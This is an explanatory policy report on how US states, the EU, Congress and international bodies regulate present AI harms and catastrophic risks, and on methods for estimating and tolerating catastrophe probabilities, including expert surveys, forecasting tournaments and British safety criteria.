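The charge of speculation is weaker when misuse is considered separately from superintelligence. A biological attack doesn't require a self-sufficient AI economy, and most of Richards and colleagues' checkpoints would not give warning of one. The argument about limited time and money still applies, because a bill on biological misuse takes up committee time just as a bill on extinction would. "Long-term" still fairly describes a gradual handover of decisions to AI, which could take decades. It also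 fits some accounts of superintelligence, though their timing is disputed.

The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* suggests paying more attention to the period 5 to 15 years ahead. It bases this on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that the effects of a new technology are hard to predict while it is easy to change, and by the time they are clear, it is often too late to change it. Focusing on this period is a compromise that leaves enough evidence to plan and enough time to act. For people drafting policy, this favours rules that apply to current models and include fixed review dates.

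A statute can avoid the labels "near-term" and "long-term" by stating each distinction that matters. Its purpose clause might refer to "severe harm that current or foreseeable AI systems could cause, suddenly or over time". This wording covers both a pathogen release next month and a slow loss of control over public institutions, without requiring agreement on which is long-term. The operative clauses would still have to treat the two differently, because testing an AI system before its release may detect the pathogen risk, but only years of monitoring could detect a gradual loss of control.

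## How laws and official reports join or separate present harms and catastrophes

Legislators can address catastrophes and the harms AI already causes by writing separate statutes, by writing one statute with different duties for each, or by working from a single list of risks. US states have mostly passed separate statutes, while the European Union put both in one. International reports, China's official framework and a revoked American executive order each use a single list.

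### Separate statutes in the American states

California, New York and Illinois each regulate frontier models in one law and leave most other AI harms to separate laws. California, for example, has statutes on companion chatbots, deepfake pornography and the disclosure of training data. The law firm Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* tells companies to follow two tracks of state regulation, one for frontier models and one for algorithmic fairness. Its main example of the fairness track is Colorado.

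Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, credit, insurance or education. It had no compute threshold, so it could cover a simple scoring program as well as a frontier model. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using the systems had to assess their effects, notify the people concerned and offer them an appeal.

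That law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and Colorado rewrote the Act before any court ruled. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It relies mainly on notifying the people affected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The law firm Proskauer reported that the state's attorney general proposed rules in August for carrying out the new law.

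Separate statutes let lawmakers tailor each law to the harm it addresses. Training compute is a rough guide to whether a model could help with a pathogen, but it is almost no use for judging whether a hiring program discriminates. A threshold of 50 casualties would likewise exclude cases where a computer wrongly rejects a mortgage application.

When statutes are separate, one can also fail without affecting the others. Colorado's retreat on discrimination left the frontier laws untouched, and Illinois enacted its own frontier law less than two months later. Narrow laws may also be easier to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones close to existing company practice became law. The paper treats this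 as useful experimentation, but it may also mean that companies can accept these laws because they require little that companies weren't already doing.

This design's weakness is that it leaves some harms uncovered. California's chatbot law partly fills one gap by requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. But the hypothetical faulty update that grounded airlines and closed hospitals would still fall outside both the frontier laws and a discrimination law like Colorado's. The trading crash would too, though an existing financial rule might cover it.

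The gradual handover of decisions to AI systems is a harder case. A law like Colorado's applies to each loan that an AI system helps refuse, but its enforcers don't have to check whether the bank could still lend without the system. A legislature that prefers separate statutes could reduce this problem by requiring one agency to collect incident reports under all of them and report each year on serious harms that none of the statutes covers.

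### One law with tiers in the European Union

The EU AI Act sorts most AI by what people use it for and adds a separate set of rules for general-purpose models.

- **Prohibited uses** include social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and emotion recognition at work or in schools, with some exceptions.
- **High-risk uses** include hiring, credit scoring, education, policing, migration control and the operation of critical infrastructure. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts belongs here too. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and design for human oversight.
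- **Transparency duties** apply to chatbots, which must identify themselves as AI, and to deepfakes, which need a label.
- **General-purpose models** carry duties of their own. Every provider has to document its model, and providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute, a tenth of the American states' threshold, and the European Commission can designate smaller models.

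One AI model can fall under several of these rules. If a company builds hiring software on a frontier model, the model's developer has to assess the risk of biological attacks, and the software company has to address bias in its data and provide for human oversight. The developer must also give the software company the information it needs to comply. Separate American statutes do not link the two companies in this way.

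The Act also covers a step in the gradual handover that the state frontier laws do not. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so a lending system must allow a person to understand its output and override it. This requirement protects human judgement in individual decisions, but it does not oblige the bank to keep enough trained staff to take all the decisions back.

Legislators wrote the tiers at different times. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and the EU rushed to add them after ChatGPT appeared, as CSIS recounts. These rules were easy to add, which is an argument for a tiered law, because a legislature can attach a new tier to existing definitions and institutions when the technology changes.

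It can also postpone one tier and leave the others alone, which the EU did in 2026.

| Part of the Act | Original date of application | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses in the original Act | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
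| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the Commission can already fine a frontier developer that fails to assess systemic risks, while a vendor of discriminatory hiring software has another year before the high-risk duties apply. The vendor must still follow older laws on discrimination and data protection. The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, and companies had also pressed for simpler rules. Concern about extinction had little to do with the delay, though critics who fear that attention to catastrophe will displace attention to present harms could point to the order in which the rules took effect.

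The high-risk tier also suits some AI systems poorly because its method comes from product safety law, in which a manufacturer checks a product before selling it. That works for a lift but less well for hiring software, whose bias may show only in use. To compensate, the Act requires monitoring after sale, and some users, including public bodies, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. How well this works will remain unknown until the duties apply.

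A single statute still leaves some gaps. AI used as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure is high-risk, but an agent that writes updates for ordinary office computers might not be, even if thousands of hospitals and airlines use those computers.

### One list of risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups harms by cause rather than by date, which gives present and future harms equal standing. Its chapter on malicious use covers scams and fake intimate images alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The chapter on malfunctions covers unreliable systems and loss of control, and the chapter on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy.

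This arrangement helps people notice shared remedies. A developer that watches for accounts running scams can use some of the same methods to find accounts seeking help with a weapon. The report makes no policy recommendations, however, so it did not need to address which of the two deserves more money.

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had a section on bias, which it treated as a kind of malfunction. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and has no such section. Bias is still a problem, so a government that used the 2026 edition as its agenda would need another source on it.

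The World Internet Conference lists five areas of risk, from crime to existential catastrophe, and adds a rule for choosing a response. It recommends rapid containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and long-term monitoring and early adjustment for those that accumulate slowly, such as effects on employment and education. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends dangerous-capability tests before release, thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. This rule is more useful to a drafter than the list because it connects the type of harm to the type of duty. The framework does not cover military AI.

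China's national standards committee for cybersecurity issued the country's official AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers risks in the technology itself, risks from its applications and wider effects that follow from them. It includes discrimination, lost jobs and emotional dependence on chatbots alongside loss of control and assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The first version, a year earlier, mentioned both kinds of danger, but the second gives loss of control more prominence and makes preventing it one of the Framework's principles.

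The Framework is guidance. China regulates recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI through separate, binding rules, so Chinese law is closer to the American pattern than it appears from the Framework alone.

#### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, called for government action on safety and security, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international cooperation. To address catastrophic risk, it required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower. On civil rights, it directed agencies to issue guidance on matters such as discrimination in housing and hiring, and to look for bias in the use of AI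 in criminal justice and public benefits.

The two halves of Biden's executive order had different legal force, though this was not apparent from the headings. Biden could demand reports from frontier developers under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. He had no comparable emergency power to create new duties for landlords or employers, so the half on present harms relied on agencies and existing law.

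President Donald Trump revoked the entire order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Some of the agencies' work under it survived, but the revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty as well as the instructions on civil rights. A statute would have been harder to undo. But putting both subjects in one measure lets opponents attack them together, and gives those who object to one part a reason to vote against all of it.

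The 10<sup>26</sup> figure outlived the order. State legislators adopted it for their frontier laws, while discrimination went into different bills.

### The June 2026 bargain

Congress has also considered combining present harms and catastrophes by regulating catastrophic risk nationally and limiting what states may do about present harms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, would have created national duties on catastrophic risk and suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft on 4 June 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties.

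The duties fell mainly on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers would have to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models, and submit to audits by private organisations that CAISI licensed. The draft used the states' casualty and damage figures but dropped the single-incident rule, which would have made it stricter in that respect than the laws it replaced.

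In return, no state could make, keep or enforce "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft exempted laws of general application, common-law claims, laws on what happens upon or after a model's deployment, and the powers it gave to states.

According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". California would lose its rule that developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of its rule on marking AI-generated images, audio and video. States could keep general laws on civil rights, labour, consumer privacy and child sexual abuse material.

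The draft made no distinction between "federalized" and "pre-empted", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out, although "federalized" sounds gentler. The text leaves unclear exactly which parts of the three frontier laws it would pre-empt. California's law requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, and the state could have argued that this requirement concerns deployment, not development.

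#### Where the line falls

Many state laws mix rules for developing AI models with rules for offering them to the public, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one that requires changes to how a company trains or tests a model before release might not.

A state that wants to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide could penalise a company whose chatbot does so in conversation with a user. That law would apply after deployment, whatever the company had to do to comply. A law that prescribed a method of training would instead regulate development. Colorado's original Act would have been vulnerable to a challenge where it placed duties on developers. A state drafter who expected a clause like this one would do better to regulate what deployed systems do.

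The pre-emption clause was also wider than the federal duties meant to replace state law. It covered the development of *any* AI model, while the duties applied only to frontier developers. For example, the draft would have suspended a state law requiring the developer of a small biological design tool to test it for dangerous uses before release, but would have put no federal duty on that developer unless it also trained frontier models. This mismatch would weaken protection against catastrophe as well as against present harms.

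The suspension would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said this would force Congress to stay engaged. But the audit requirement would have expired at the same time, so if Congress had deadlocked, the states would have regained their power and the federal audits would have ended.

### Who objected, and why

The opposition came from both parties and included groups worried about present harms and groups worried about catastrophe. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor of state protection into a federal ceiling. He argued that states had protected families for two decades while Congress stalled. His group had already begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state against pre-emption.

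Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's provisions on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought they did not justify preempting state law. In his view, a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft fails that test because federal law would regulate only a few of the models that states could no longer regulate.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project went further in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), saying that the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". That is an overstatement, because the draft preserved general laws and rules on deployment and added audits that California and New York do not require. Her fear is more reasonable for future laws specifically about how developers build models, because the draft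 would have given companies a new ground for challenging those laws in court.

The leaders of the American Federation of Teachers and the flight attendants' union called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter". NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected to the duties that the draft paired with pre-emption and warned that audits could expose trade secrets. Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted that the government would have enough staff to enforce those duties.

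The draft let state attorneys general receive confidential reports and sue developers. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have stopped until the federal one ended. It could have resumed only if a court dismissed the federal claims without a binding decision on the merits. A federal government that wanted to protect a company could therefore have blocked a state's suit by bringing a weak case and settling it cheaply.

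### The case for one national rule

In a joint article quoted in Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that protections should not exist only "in a handful of states" and that developers should not have to deal with dozens of legal regimes. They also wrote that the rules must be able to survive changes of government.

The argument is particularly strong for catastrophes. A pathogen designed with the help of a Californian model can kill people in Ohio, who cannot vote in California. Judging whether a model gives useful help with a weapon may require classified knowledge that no state agency has. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with the $15 million the agency had.

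The complaint about a patchwork is weaker. Companies do face many different state laws on chatbots, privacy and automated decisions, but the draft would most clearly have displaced the frontier laws, which already agree on most points. Illinois requires audits and the deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a developer that meets the strictest of these rules will usually satisfy the others.

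The draft national rule copied most of its structure from state laws, and Illinois had passed its audit requirement only days before the draft appeared. If Congress had enacted the ten-year halt to state AI regulation that it considered in 2025, there might have been no state frontier laws to copy. CSIS concludes that Congress should let state rules develop and draw on the results. This leaves room for national legislation but favours waiting until experience shows which state rules work. California's law had been in force for only five months when the draft appeared.

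### Pre-emption by December 2026

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed pre-emption of state AI laws from a budget bill. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) interprets the vote as a clear rejection of central control but expects the pressure for it to persist. That December, lawmakers also kept pre-emption out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

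Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but a lawsuit can still influence a legislature, and Colorado weakened its Act while two lawsuits were pending.

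ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June 2026 that states elsewhere were still legislating. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) concluded that overriding the states would take a bipartisan deal, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, takes the frontier provisions out of the larger draft and narrows the pre-emption clause. The new clause covers new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, it preserves general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors and the states' own purchasing rules. This fits much better than the June clause, because states would lose power only where the federal bill itself imposes duties.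 A state could still regulate discrimination or chatbots without having to decide whether its law touched "development".

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill or any other statute that overrides state AI laws. The November elections changed the negotiations. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but sees an opening for a federal standard.

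On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. That would answer Carson's complaint about a ceiling, but it would require someone to compare the state and federal laws. A state law that requires incident reports within 72 hours is plainly stricter than a federal law that allows 15 days. A state law that covers more kinds of harm but has lower fines is harder to rank. A floor would be easier to apply if the statute told courts to compare individual duties, such as reporting deadlines, rather than whole laws.

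## Estimating how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk to accept

AI has never caused a catastrophe that killed a million people, so nobody can estimate the chance of one by counting past cases, as insurers do with house fires. The lack of past cases sets only a weak upper limit. If an event is equally likely every year and has not happened in 50 years, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance is still about 6% a year. For example, no biological attack in the past 50 years has killed a million people, which is consistent with a chance of 2% a year, and AI may have raised the chance recently. Analysts therefore either split the event into steps and estimate the probability of each, or ask experts how likely the whole event is.

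### A pathway model

Chin describes in words how a catastrophe unfolds, from a hazard (a model that can help make a biological weapon) through an event (someone releases a pathogen) to the consequences. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) quantify the risk from such a sequence by multiplying how often someone starts it, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm it then does. They first estimate each quantity without AI, then estimate how much AI changes it, using evidence such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill.

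The example below uses invented numbers for groups that try to start a pandemic.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that begin an attempt each year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that a group obtains materials and equipment | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it then makes a working pathogen | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that it then releases the pathogen before anyone stops it | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the outbreak then kills more than a million people | 10% | 10% |
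| Result: catastrophes per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The columns differ only in the laboratory step. Because the model multiplies its steps together, a fivefold increase in that step also increases the result fivefold. If such an outbreak kills 3 million people on average, the expected toll rises from 300 to 1,500 deaths a year, although the actual toll would be zero in almost every year.

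A fivefold cut at any other step would cancel the increase. For example, if suppliers' checks on customers lowered the chance of obtaining materials from 10% to 2%, the figure with AI would return to 1 in 10,000. Without that cut, if AI also doubled both the number of groups and their chance of obtaining materials, the figure would be 1 in 500.

Small errors multiply in the same way. If every number in the right-hand column could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be anywhere from 1 in 64,000 to about 1 in 60. The extremes are unlikely, since all five errors would have to be in the same direction. To account for this, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range as well as a best guess at each step. A computer then draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This procedure, called a Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of results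 in which the likelier ones appear more often.

Each percentage in the table assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, which is easy to forget when filling it in. A group that has bought restricted equipment is probably more competent than average, so it is also more likely to succeed in the laboratory. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, models these dependencies with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

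The method works best where attacks are frequent enough to supply data, and Murray and colleagues have tested it mainly on cybercrime. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption, so it would be of little use for estimating the risk of gradually handing decisions over to AI. A pathway model also leaves out any route to catastrophe that its makers did not think of.

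### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed experts directly for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the experts see how the others answered and why, and can change their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements caused only by misreading a question.

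The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all of them. They came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Nearly half worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at frontier AI companies. Each participant rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

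The 24 risks came from an earlier synthesis of 74 lists:

| Area | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
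| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Society and environment | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety | Misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; risks from interacting agents |

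For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it met any one of ten descriptions, including more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion, infrastructure collapse across several countries, and worldwide democratic collapse.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table lists the six risks for which Saeri and colleagues report or imply a figure in both scenarios.

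| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how accurate the experts are. With mitigations, the averages for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

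The fall between the scenarios does not measure the effect of any particular policy. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in one sentence, so one expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing system. It is also unclear whether experts counted California's frontier AI law, which came in during the first month of the survey, as business as usual.

#### Which experts, and which average

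People who study AI risk may do so because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts, and that asking people only about their own speciality may add to this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an extreme example of a self-selected group, 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards.

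Choosing people without a special interest also has a problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. The survey cannot show whether studying AI safety makes people worried or whether worried people are more likely to study it.

The choice of average also affects the estimate. The Delphi figures are means, which a minority of high answers can pull upwards. If 80% of a panel answers 5% and the rest answer 60%, the mean is 16%, although most of the panel thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, so this effect could be large.

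#### Overlap between the risks

A pandemic that someone started with AI help could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Because of such overlaps, readers can't add the 24 figures together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask about. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they all described the same event. The real chance lies somewhere between, since the same careless race between companies could set off several of them.

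#### How far the money threshold drives the result

According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, participants had to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A financial loss of $100 billion therefore made a risk catastrophic even if nobody died. The harm also did not have to come from a single event, so an expert could reasonably count losses of $20 billion a year over five years as catastrophic. One participant wrote that it would be hard to keep yearly losses from biased models below $20 billion.

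The study's pilot version set the threshold at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion after testers pointed out that some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage each year. The higher figure is still easier to reach than the death toll of one million. Treating the two as equal values a life at $100,000, while US agencies use values above $10 million when they assess safety rules.

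Because participants gave one set of answers for all ten kinds of harm, nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities concerns mass death. The financial test probably explains much of the result for fraud or discrimination. It explains less for weapons, where large death tolls are easier to imagine, though that category also includes cyberattacks. It is therefore a mistake to read the headline result as a 10% chance of a million deaths.

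### Forecasting tournaments

Some researchers prefer to rely on superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on political and economic questions. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists estimated the risk of the same catastrophes, then tried to change one another's minds. The specialists' estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with one of the organisers.

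The gap was wider for near-term AI risk. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. AI specialists' estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters' estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up project that brought together 22 people from the two sides to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. This approach is sensible because few of the forecasters will be alive in 2100 to check their forecasts.

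The same institute's regular panel has produced newer forecasts, the latest from May and June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). In September the institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) justifies this by noting that one model had matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July.

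| Who forecast AI catastrophe, and when | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, mid-2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

All four rows concern the death of at least a tenth of humanity, now more than 800 million people. The two expert panels had different members, so the lower 2026 figures don't show that experts have become less worried. The four AI models' forecasts for 2050 also differed, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

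These figures are far below the Delphi study's, in large part because they are for a different event. When the institute asked in 2026 about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, the median expert put the chance by 2050 at 62%. The median superforecaster put it at 70%, although superforecasters usually give lower estimates than experts. Members of the public said 35%. Forecasters seem to agree that AI will cause serious accidents and attacks, and to disagree mainly about whether one could grow to a global scale.

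The experts also expect the risk to depend on how fast AI progresses. Their estimate for 2050 was 1% if AI remained a capable assistant and 5% if by 2030 it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

People who forecast elections well may still misjudge AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests such as mathematics problems. By the second year the experts had corrected their forecasts, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' very low estimates of catastrophic risk from 2022. It is weaker evidence that the experts were right about catastrophe, since a person can predict test scores well and still misjudge what people will do with the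 models.

### How much risk is tolerable

Regulators of dangerous industries have had to decide how likely a disaster may be before they require changes. The best-known British scheme, set out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* by Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. People may ignore a "broadly acceptable" risk, much as they ignore small daily dangers. They put up with a "tolerable" risk for its benefits, but whoever creates it must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. An "unacceptable" risk rules out the activity, whatever its benefits, except in unusual circumstances. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says that operators of major hazard sites must reduce a risk in this top region "almost irrespective of cost".

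HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people in a single event is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to a group of industrial plants. After improvements to the plants, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on this political judgement about one place, and it calls its criteria guidelines, not rigid benchmarks.

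To compare it with the Delphi study, one has to convert a five-year probability into a yearly one. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>. A 10% chance of catastrophe means that this equals 0.9:

*p* = 1 − 0.9<sup>1/5</sup> ≈ 0.021, or 2.1% a year.

The Delphi reference level is roughly 100 times HSE's limit of 0.02% a year. Saeri and colleagues write that many frameworks would call such a risk intolerable, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, their summary for general readers, says "most" instead of "many".

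The comparison is loose, however, for reasons that push in different directions.

- HSE's limit applies to one industrial site, while each Delphi figure covers AI across the whole world. A country with 100 sites exactly at the limit would face a 2% chance a year of a disaster at one of them, nearly the same as the Delphi figure.
- The limit is for 50 deaths, and a million deaths should surely have a stricter one. A common way to extend it lowers the tolerable frequency in proportion to the death toll. That would give 1 in 100 million a year, and the Delphi level would be about 2 million times higher.
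- A Delphi catastrophe may involve no deaths at all, in which case HSE's limit does not apply.
- Engineers can estimate how often a tank or valve fails from records of similar equipment. The Delphi figures are averages of personal beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues say they use 10% only as a reference level.

The unit in which risk is measured matters most to anyone who wants to write a limit into law. Murray and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A rule for AI would also need a unit, such as each frontier developer each year. Ten developers, each with a 1 in 5,000 risk per year, would together create a yearly risk of about 1 in 500, so the legislature would have to decide whether to tighten each developer's limit whenever a new company entered the field.

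### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Debate over these estimates intensified in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Such estimates are called P(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists examples ranging from 0% for the AI scientist Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky.

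Much like Loi and colleagues, Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such figures are falsely precise, because they sound scientific but have no data behind them. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, compares giving one to making up a number because there are too many real considerations to keep in mind. People also drop the conditions attached to these numbers when they repeat them. Shendruk's article, for example, changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

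Risk descriptions without numbers have a different weakness, which is that readers can interpret them very differently. The safety researcher Paul Christiano said that month that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). A reader could take "meaningful" to be 1% or 40%. Murray and colleagues argue that a numerical estimate is easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply cybercrime losses by ten and they barely change, its makers have to revise it. Unlike a single P(doom), a pathway model also shows which step two people disagree about.

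This argument supports making detailed estimates for near-term events rather than a single estimate for extinction, because experience can improve the near-term estimates. Nobody would survive extinction to correct the single estimate, and 50 years without extinction would not refute an estimate of 10%.

Regulators can also act without a probability. HSE expects companies to start with recognised good practice "irrespective of specific risk estimates". For example, a machine with exposed moving parts needs a guard, even if nobody has calculated the chance of an injury. When the likelihood is very uncertain, HSE may give more weight to how bad the consequences would be. It also warns against "paralysis by analysis", in which people use demands for more information as an excuse to put off a decision.

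Britain has sometimes regulated even when the estimated risk was low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that offer certain adventure activities, because the public wanted a high standard of care for children. The official consultation had acknowledged that the historical death rate was low and that licensing was normally used for much more dangerous work.

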